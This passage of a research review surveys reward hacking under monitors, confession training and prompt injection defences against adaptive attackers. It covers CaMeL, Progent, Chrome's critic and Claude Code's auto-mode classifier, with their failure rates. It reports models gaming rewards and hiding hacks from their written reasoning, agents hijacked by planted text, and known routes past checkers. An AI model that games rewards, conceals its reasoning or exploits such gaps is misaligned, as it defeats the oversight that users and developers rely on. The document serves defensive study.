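Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. When the starting success rate was 49% instead of 20%, 60% of runs without a monitor ended in hacking, instead of all of them, and hacking began about 70 steps later. The inequality above can't explain this, because hacking always earns more reward than honesty when there is no monitor. The reason is probably the one Lyu and colleagues found, that GRPO reinforces a hack less when honest answers to the same problem also earn rewards. The inequality does suggest that a less accurate monitor is enough to prevent hacking when the policy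 can solve more problems. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference.

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons on the other two tasks. They used easier problems, made the monitors quicker to raise a flag, and either replaced the judge with a more capable one or had the probe screen responses. The table gives the change in the rate of reward hacking, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor:

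| Task | Improved judge | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −23.2 | −22.4 |
| Biographies | −86.2 | −9 |

On medical questions, both monitors reduced hacking to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by at most about a point. On biographies, the simple judge did not reduce hacking, but the improved one suppressed it fully. The probe failed there because it caught only about 30% of the invented facts that the policy later wrote, compared with 68% of those in the probe's training data. Judges therefore look like the safer choice for a new task, and probes are worth adding when a developer has examples of the actual hack.

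All of these results come from one small model on tasks with a single known loophole. The researchers could label every hack, which let them choose thresholds and measure success. The firm could not label every hack by its payment agent, so it would need another way to tell whether fewer flags meant fewer bad plans or better-disguised ones.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Qwen3-4B answered without writing any reasoning first, but many current models do write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), and it can be the best place to look for cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, used as a monitor, could detect reward hacking by the stronger o3-mini far better from its reasoning than from its actions and outputs alone. Adding the monitor's verdicts to the reward made agents behave better under light optimisation. But Wong and colleagues note that a policy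 trained this way can keep hacking while its reasoning no longer reveals it.

In a small Google training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

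If those features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become about 126. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half when it had increased. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, though it comes from one comparison of small runs.

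Anthropic, like Google, has had such accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning in Claude Mythos's training to the reward function. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. It shows how easily written reasoning can reach the reward function by mistake, but exposure alone isn't evidence that the models learned to hide anything, because that depends on whether the reasoning affected the reward.

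### Rewarding confessions separately

If penalties teach a model to hide its shortcuts, a developer could instead let it admit them without penalty. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers a task and earns the usual reward. The system then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, reports whether it followed them, and notes anything it was unsure about. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

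The argument depends on that separation. In the programming task with a penalty of 3 points, a policy that hacks and escapes detection earns 3 points more than one that is caught, so it is directly rewarded for concealment. When the confession is rewarded separately, admitting the hack does not reduce the task reward, even if that reward is badly flawed, and denying it gains nothing unless the judge believes the denial. Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge, because a convincing false account takes more work.

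They tested the model on 12 evaluations meant to provoke various kinds of bad behaviour. In 11 of them, the model confessed in at least half of the cases where it had misbehaved. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed is higher. If a model misbehaves 20% of the time, for example, a rate of 4.4% means that it fails to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of their honesty was present before training.

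A confession is itself a self-evaluation, so it may be biased too. The model judges an answer from its own earlier turn, the setup in which Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias. Rewarding honesty could train away some of that leniency, but only where the judge can see that the confession is wrong. Joglekar and colleagues attribute most missed confessions to the model not realising it had done anything wrong, which rewarding honesty cannot fix. For example, an agent that believed a forged email would sincerely report that it had paid the right account.

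A confession also doesn't prevent the hack; it only gives the firm a chance to respond. If the firm rejects or retrains on every plan whose confession mentions a skipped check, the confession once again affects the reward for the plan, and the agent has a reason not to confess. The firm could safely use confessions to halt individual payments, or to find and repair flaws in its reviewer, as long as the confessions don't affect the agent's training reward for the plans.

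### What the grader has to get right

RubricArmor's quality judge has the easiest task, because the attacker identifies a specific defect and the judge only has to confirm it. The judge does this before training, so no policy has yet adapted to its errors. During training, the policy can make thousands of attempts to exploit any defects left in the rubric.

The most demanding assumption is that the monitor can recognise hacks that change in response to its verdicts. Its accuracy on a fixed test matters less than whether its errors form a pattern that the policy can learn. Experiments by Wong and colleagues show that this assumption often fails unless the monitor is strong and honest answers have a good chance of succeeding at the task.

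A true admission makes a confession easier to judge because it shows where to look. The judge must still reject enough false denials that admitting earns more on average than denying. Suppose a confession earns 1 point when the judge accepts it as honest. If the judge accepts every true admission, a false denial earns less on average as long as the judge sometimes rejects it. But if the judge accepts only 80% of true admissions and 90% of false denials, a false denial earns more on average, 0.9 points compared with 0.8.

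Each of these graders would miss the same payment fraud if given only the plan and the email, because neither contains the supplier's real bank details. Access to the firm's records would help the quality judge recognise that a phone number belongs to the thief, the monitor detect that a check never took place, and the confession's judge reject a sincere but mistaken report.

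## Tests of prompt injection defences against adaptive attackers

When Wong and colleagues trained a policy against a monitor, the monitor's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how many hacks it would catch later. Tests of prompt injection defences have a similar problem. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of attacks, but an attacker can write a new attack that isn't in any of them.

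### Where the defences act

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 41 published defences by where they act. Eighteen act on text, seven on the model, and sixteen on what the agent may execute.

Text-level defences change or screen what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the input so that the model can tell the user's instructions from outside data. Detectors, often small classifiers, read outside data such as a supplier's email before the agent does and block it if it looks like an injection.

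Most model-level defences retrain the model. StruQ puts the user's request and the outside data in separate sections of the input, then trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data section. The model learns to carry out the request and ignore the planted instructions. Meta SecAlign has the same aim but trains on preferences between safe and unsafe responses.

Execution-level defences assume that outside text may fool the model, so they limit what happens next. Progent checks each tool call against rules. For example, a firm could allow transfers only to accounts in its own supplier records. An ordinary program applies the rules, so the wording of an email cannot override them, although a language model may have written them. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the clerk's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent proposes the same tool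 calls again, the outside text probably caused them, and MELON raises an alarm.

### Separating the plan from the data

The best-known execution-level design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs the plan:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request, but not the email, and writes the plan as code in a restricted form of Python.
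2. The interpreter runs this code and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a value from the email, such as the amount owed, a second model reads the email and extracts it. This model has no way to send instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags before passing the value to a tool.

An instruction in the email to forward the firm's accounts would have no effect, because the plan has no such step and the email cannot add one. Payment fraud is harder to stop, because the plan already calls for an account number and the thief's email supplies one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the sequence of actions, which the separation prevents, from attacks on the values those actions use. Only the tags can stop attacks on values, and only if the firm has a suitable rule, such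 as one requiring an account number from an email to match the firm's records.

An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs. Suppose the code pays an invoice immediately if it matches the purchase order and otherwise asks the clerk. An attacker who knows the order can forge a matching invoice, and the code will pay it without asking. This is called *branch steering*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems, acknowledges that its own design permits it.

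The same paper acknowledges a published criticism of CaMeL's tags. For example, a variable might start as "no approval needed" and change only if the email mentions a new bank. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depends on what the email left out.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded.

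The loss may be larger on real work. Wang, Li and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences cannot handle tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it finds along the way, such as following the steps in a configuration file. They built a benchmark of such tasks and tested eight defences on it. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to a different tool, but did little against those that changed a value inside a permitted call, such as the account number in a payment. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even when there was no attack. These tests used only GPT-4o mini and did not include CaMeL.

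Defences that track where data came from also depend on correct labels. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that insiders and mislabelled sources defeat these defences, so some cases still need a classifier to judge the content. One such case would be an email that a thief sends from a supplier's hacked mailbox.

### Reflection as a defence

A reviewer that can halt the agent also limits what it executes, but the reviewer is itself a model that injected text can influence. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such reviews help. The ReAct agents it studied seldom reconsidered an action once they had written down the intention to take it. When the researchers wrote that intention into the agent's first thought, attacks that opened with a harmless request succeeded at least 95% of the time on all four models.

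They therefore placed the review after the agent had read outside text and written a thought, but before it acted. They tried three versions. The first added an instruction to the agent's prompt to reconsider safety after each thought. In the second, a separate model looked for signs that the agent itself had doubts. In the third, a separate checker judged whether it was safe and appropriate to go on. The table gives the attack success rate for ordinary injections:

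| Review | Mixtral | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 70.5% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Agent reconsiders | 27.1% | 62.8% | 48.7% | 11.6% |
| Checker looks for doubt | 28.3% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| Checker judges safety | 4.0% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Asking the agent to reconsider cut attack success by a relative 11% to 15% on three models and raised it slightly on the fourth. Checking whether the agent expressed doubt did not help much more, presumably because an agent fully persuaded by the text expresses none. The strict checker cut success by 87% or more on every model, and did about as well when a harmless request came before the harmful one.

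It also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts, while the checker that looked for doubt flagged none. At a 16% false alarm rate, about 41% of legitimate payments that required three checks would be stopped at least once, assuming false alarms were independent. GPT-4o wrote the harmless thoughts, so the rate on a real agent's thoughts could be quite different. The attacks were fixed, and none was designed to get past the checker.

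*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, from October 2026, trains the agent itself to reflect before each action. The researchers began with records of agents correctly completing 402 user tasks, such as booking hotels and sending email, and planted instructions in 38% of the tool results. At every step, the agent to be trained proposed three actions, some of which obeyed the planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the reflection, using these proposals as examples of what could go wrong. The finished set had 22,339 steps, each with a reflection followed by the correct action. It covers the agent's own mistakes rather than a fixed set of other models' errors.

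On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, training cut the attack success rate from 7.6% to 1.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.0% to 1.1% for Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, training raised the share of tasks the Llama agent completed from 28% to 37% but lowered the Qwen agent's share from 61% to 52%. The Llama agent was still vulnerable on banking tasks, where 5.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.4% for Meta SecAlign.

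The method has also faced an adaptive attacker. RL-Hammer uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each agent. These are the success rates at the end of the attacker's training:

| Agent | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.5% | 69.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5% | not tested | 17.0% |

On fixed attacks, Meta SecAlign did slightly better overall than the other defence for Llama (1.0% against 1.3%), so the fixed test did not reveal the gap that appeared under adaptive attack.

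Most of the benefit came from comparing actions. When the researchers left that comparison out of Qwen's training data, the adaptive attacker succeeded 65% of the time, even though the agent still learned to restate the user's goal and point out the injection. Switching off the written reasoning also weakened the defence, raising the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 1.1% to 14.3%.

This evidence is better than most defences have, but it comes from one kind of automated attacker, two training runs per agent and 100 test cases. An attacker who succeeds one time in six is still a serious threat to a payment system. Stronger attackers may also exist, since Meta SecAlign did even worse in another study.

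### Twelve defences and stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, using whichever method they thought most likely to work against each. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success near zero. The team used several kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

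| Class of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 100%, 96%, 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Relying on a secret | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed every time |

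Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. RPO and Circuit Breakers instead defend against users who try to get harmful output from a model, so ten of the twelve results bear directly on prompt injection.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, with rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The researchers followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the rates in the table come from different tasks and cannot be used to rank the defences.

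A defence that withstands automated attacks can still fail against human attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* has been tested only against automated attacks. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks, and many of the texts that got through had no obvious sign of harm. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate email.

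Unlike CaMeL and Progent, none of the 12 defences enforces fixed rules on the agent's actions. MELON comes closest, since it compares proposed tool calls, but its alarm depends on how a model behaves when it reads the attacker's text. Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in the rule-based designs rests mainly on fixed tests, the kind of evidence that had made the earlier defences look strong.

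Narisetty and colleagues ran their own small adaptive test of Progent on an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed ones is probably not a strong attack, so this is weak evidence of robustness, and they call it one small data point. Progent's design is a better reason for optimism, because an attacker who fools the model must still find a harmful action that Progent's fixed rules allow.

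### What happens over repeated rounds

An attacker can be called "adaptive" for knowing how the defence works or for improving an attack through repeated tries. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates the two. Repeated tries can matter a great deal even when the attacker doesn't know how the defence works.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured it with 21 scenarios, such as assessing a vendor or checking an email for phishing. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender started afresh each time. The table shows the share of 315 contests per defender that the attacker had won by each round:

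| Round | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Stopping after one round would have revealed almost no weaknesses in any of the three. Attackers' success was still rising when the contests ended, so the last row is not an upper limit.

Extra attempts alone do not seem to explain the rise. Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts on three scenarios, with or without access to what had happened in earlier attempts. Attackers won 13 of 36 contests with that access and none without it. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, so learning from failure may depend heavily on the attacker's ability.

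Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Gemini accepted a research paper because of forged reviewer scores 26 times, compared with once for GPT-5.4 and never for Opus. Opus did worst at protecting a password from an earlier session, revealing it 30 times, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. A firm choosing a reviewer would learn more from results on the scenario closest to its own work than from the overall rate.

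A simple text-level defence had similarly uneven effects. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradicted it. Attack success across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. Forged authority stopped working in the two scenarios that relied on it, but the password leaked just as often. An attacker who knew about the paragraph might put the false claim first. A payment agent with this rule might also reject a supplier's genuine change of bank.

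The models in this benchmark had no tools, so an attacker's win means that the defender wrote something it should not have, and no money was transferred. The number of wins also depends on how a leak is defined, and a broader definition raised it from 108 to 152 out of 945.

### Limited attempts and layered defences

Real attackers may be weaker than the ones in these experiments. Someone who forges an invoice may get only a few tries before the clerk notices, usually sees no reply from the agent, and may not know which defences the firm runs. If so, several imperfect layers of defence could make an attack take more effort than it is worth, even though a determined researcher could get through all of them.

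The evidence partly supports this. In the study by Jain and colleagues, attackers rarely won in the first round, and they never won in the control experiment, where they could not see earlier results. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would seldom have. They also accept that detectors still block unsophisticated attacks.

Automated attackers are getting stronger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents search for injections in 100 scenarios and share notes as they worked. The attacks worked on even the most robust models tested. Recent Gemini models had previously seemed nearly immune, because fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a public contest among human attackers worked on them.

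This result may overstate the danger for payments, because the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, and a model might be more likely to refuse a transfer. The Gemini models also ran without the external protections that Google can add, so the result doesn't measure a layered system. Even so, Kurakin and colleagues found that every target became less resistant as the attacking model improved. Attacks will therefore probably cost less over time if the defences stay the same.

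Keeping a defence secret protects it less than the reply suggests. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know how it worked, and 95% of the time when they did.

A limit on attempts also does little to stop a thief who buys access to the same commercial agent and rehearses in private. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, which succeeded again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on the others. The thief would therefore need to know which model the firm uses, or find one with similar weaknesses. Sequences that had worked against GPT-5.4, for example, also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

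Rehearsal also affects whether an attack is profitable. A thief who spends £5,000 finding an email that works would lose money if it brought in only one payment of £4,200, but may make a large profit by sending the same email to a thousand firms.

Layers of defence help most when they force the attacker to solve different problems. To get past a second detector, an attacker mainly has to change the wording again, and an automated search can find such a change. A record of earlier attempts makes trying again less useful. When defenders in the benchmark could remember previous rounds, attack success fell from 57% to 31%, although nearly all of the drop came from one of the three scenarios. To measure how well a combination of defences works, testers have to attack the complete stack, as *DefenseComposer* (2026) does with adaptive attackers.

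For the clerk's firm, the most useful layer is probably a rule that blocks transfers to any account missing from its records. Rehearsing the email does not help the thief bypass that rule. They would first have to get the new account into the records, so the firm would need to protect the process for changing those records at least as carefully as the payment.

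## Checkers in deployed products and reported failures

Google and Anthropic have both published descriptions of how the checkers in their agents work. In both designs, the checker receives the agent's proposed action but little of what the agent has read. This blocks some of the ways that text in a supplier's email can reach the checker, but it also removes evidence the checker may need.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

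Google's Chrome browser includes an agent that can shop and do other tasks on websites. A planning model reads the pages and chooses each action, so a malicious page can influence it. In December 2025 Google announced a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action before it runs. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the critic judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

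This prevents text on a web page from reaching the critic directly. The critic will still read words from the page if the agent copies them into a payment reference and the metadata includes that field. Parker does not list the metadata fields.

The drawback is that the critic has less context. Suppose the clerk asks the browser agent to pay the supplier, and the agent proposes to send £4,200 to a certain account. The payment matches the goal, but the account may be a thief's, and the critic has neither the email nor the firm's records to check it against. Parker accepts this drawback but argues that the critic also has a simpler job, since it only approves or rejects. Even so, the right verdict on this payment depends on who owns the account, which the critic doesn't know.

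Chrome has other defences for such cases. The agent must get the user's confirmation before opening a banking site, and it tries to pause before any payment. Another check limits which websites it can act on, and a classifier scans each page for injections. Parker names CaMeL as a partial inspiration for the critic. CaMeL's planning model never reads outside text, but Chrome's does, so the critic has to recognise a hijacked plan from the actions alone. Google gave no miss rate or false alarm rate for the critic in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge how well it performs.

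### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it originally asked the user to approve most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests, many presumably without reading them closely. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model makes the decision instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

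1. Claude Code allows actions that only read information, and edits to files within the project, without any check.
2. A classifier gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on everything else. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

A block stops the action, but the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software prompts the user.

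The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the results of those calls, which keeps most outside text from reaching the classifier. It also removes the agent's own messages, so the agent can't argue for its action. This may reduce self-attribution bias too, because the classifier doesn't read the action as its own earlier turn.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Putting the messages and results back made it worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

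The classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. An account number in a payment would pose the same problem.

An injection can still hijack the agent, which does read tool results. A separate probe therefore scans the results first and adds a warning to anything suspicious. To do harm, the injection has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that the classifier rates as both safe and in line with the request. That is a real obstacle to stealing a programmer's passwords, but less of one to redirecting a payment that the clerk has already requested.

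The classifier now receives slightly more information than it did in March. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, it also receives CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard work, it receives a status report on changes that the programmer has not yet committed to the project's history. Ordinary software produces the report, so neither the agent nor a web page can use it to persuade the classifier. The instructions file carries more risk, because an outsider who got text into it would reach both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also lists the file among the places where an injection could persist from one session to the next.

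### When the user's own message carries the attack

This design depends on the user's messages being trustworthy. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's input contained the instruction for it. Users mostly want this, but they sometimes pass on text they did not write.

In February 2026, during an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine, but one step sent secret credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. The exercise preceded auto mode's release, so it did not test the classifier. Anthropic concedes, however, that a classifier has nothing anomalous to catch when the user supplies the instruction. The clerk would create the same problem by pasting the forged email into the chat and telling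 the agent to deal with it. Anthropic thinks only limits on what the agent can reach would help, such as blocking data sent to unknown addresses.

### Error rates and who measured them

Anthropic published the first error rates in its March article, from its own tests. It published later ones in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Outside companies did some of the later testing, but Anthropic hired or worked with them and reported the results.

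| Test material | Who ran the test | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that overreached | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | A research vendor, for Anthropic | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes |

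The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Reasoning made this problem worse. The quick first verdict missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, though it also blocked 8.5% of the employees' ordinary ones. The second stage, which reasons before deciding, removed nearly all of those false alarms but also reversed about one in nine of the correct blocks.

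The August study compared the classifier with people. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through a session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

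None of the testers had their own files at risk, so a programmer working on a live system might well pay more attention. The commands were also easier to recognise than overreach, which is hard to spot because the reviewer has to work out what the user has allowed. On the other hand, users in normal work now approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the high approval rate is little sign that users read them closely. The study is good evidence that the classifier does better than people who approve requests out of habit, but not that it does better than careful reviewers. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

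The results also show that an inattentive second checker adds little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

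The test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, is more informative about how to improve a checker. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Part of the remedy was therefore to restore some context from a source that an attacker could not easily write to.

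### What the missing context costs

Academic researchers have since independently tested Claude Code's auto mode and the checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran all three agents on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. A reference answer for each task defined which items the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went outside those limits (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). All three also blocked legitimate actions, at rates that did not differ significantly from their rates for actions outside the limits.

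These rates measure something different from Anthropic's 17%, and look far worse, because the benchmark's requests were deliberately vague. One asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor any tool result, so no checker could have known about it, although a cautious one could have asked.

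The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and submitted the same actions again:

| Checker | Missed, vague request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, vague request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier rates because the checkers judged the actions again. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so a single run of such a small test gives only a rough estimate.

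Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. A firm might therefore gain more from writing down which accounts its agent may pay than from buying a better checker.

Yang and colleagues also measured how access to tool results affects a checker's miss rate. They used one checking procedure with nine models and varied what information the models received. With vague requests, adding the tool results did not reduce misses overall (58% without them and 62% with them). When the limits were explicit, adding them cut misses from 9% to 2%. The miss rate fell most for cancelled jobs, from 60% to 4%. In those cases, the command contains only a number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result.

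The experiment measures a drawback of the design Anthropic chose, but not its benefit. All the out-of-scope actions came from harmless requests, and no planted text reached the checkers. The experiment therefore can't settle whether showing tool results to a checker would do more harm by allowing successful injections than good by reducing honest mistakes.

Using a stronger checking model did not make up for the missing information. With a stronger model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 in Codex and from 25 to 26 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a second-stage verdict, and the software blocks any action without one. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

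Some of Codex's remaining errors occurred because its checker did not enforce its own ratings. The checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it correctly gave 30 medium-risk actions a low authorisation rating but approved 16 of them anyway, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

A checker cannot detect some dangers just by reading the user's request and the agent's command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had requested, but one command also overwrote source code and the other also deleted three database tables. The paper describes an alternative that first runs the command in an isolated environment and gives the checker a short report of what changed. This report led the checker to block both commands, and the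 agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The report gives the checker evidence that the agent did not write, but it could still contain planted text if it quotes changed files.

### Zero per cent and 80 per cent

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Opus 5 in auto mode on 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported an attack on the same model and mode that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in small samples.

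The samples were very small. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports three successes in five runs for one version of the attack, and three in five and four in five for two others. Three in five is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%. Even 15% is well above zero, so chance does not explain the difference.

Both figures can be true because they are success rates for different attacks. Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks tuned against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Rehberger, like the adaptive attackers in laboratory tests, targeted the specific system he was testing. His attack was also of a different kind. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, first described it as an injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model never follows any malicious instruction. Instead, the agent's surroundings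 make a reasonable-looking action harmful. A probe that searches for planted instructions therefore finds none, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request detects no mismatch.

Although no attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The test is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, which left auto mode with almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are more useful because the checker there cut attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%, though OpenAI had released a newer version of the checker by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

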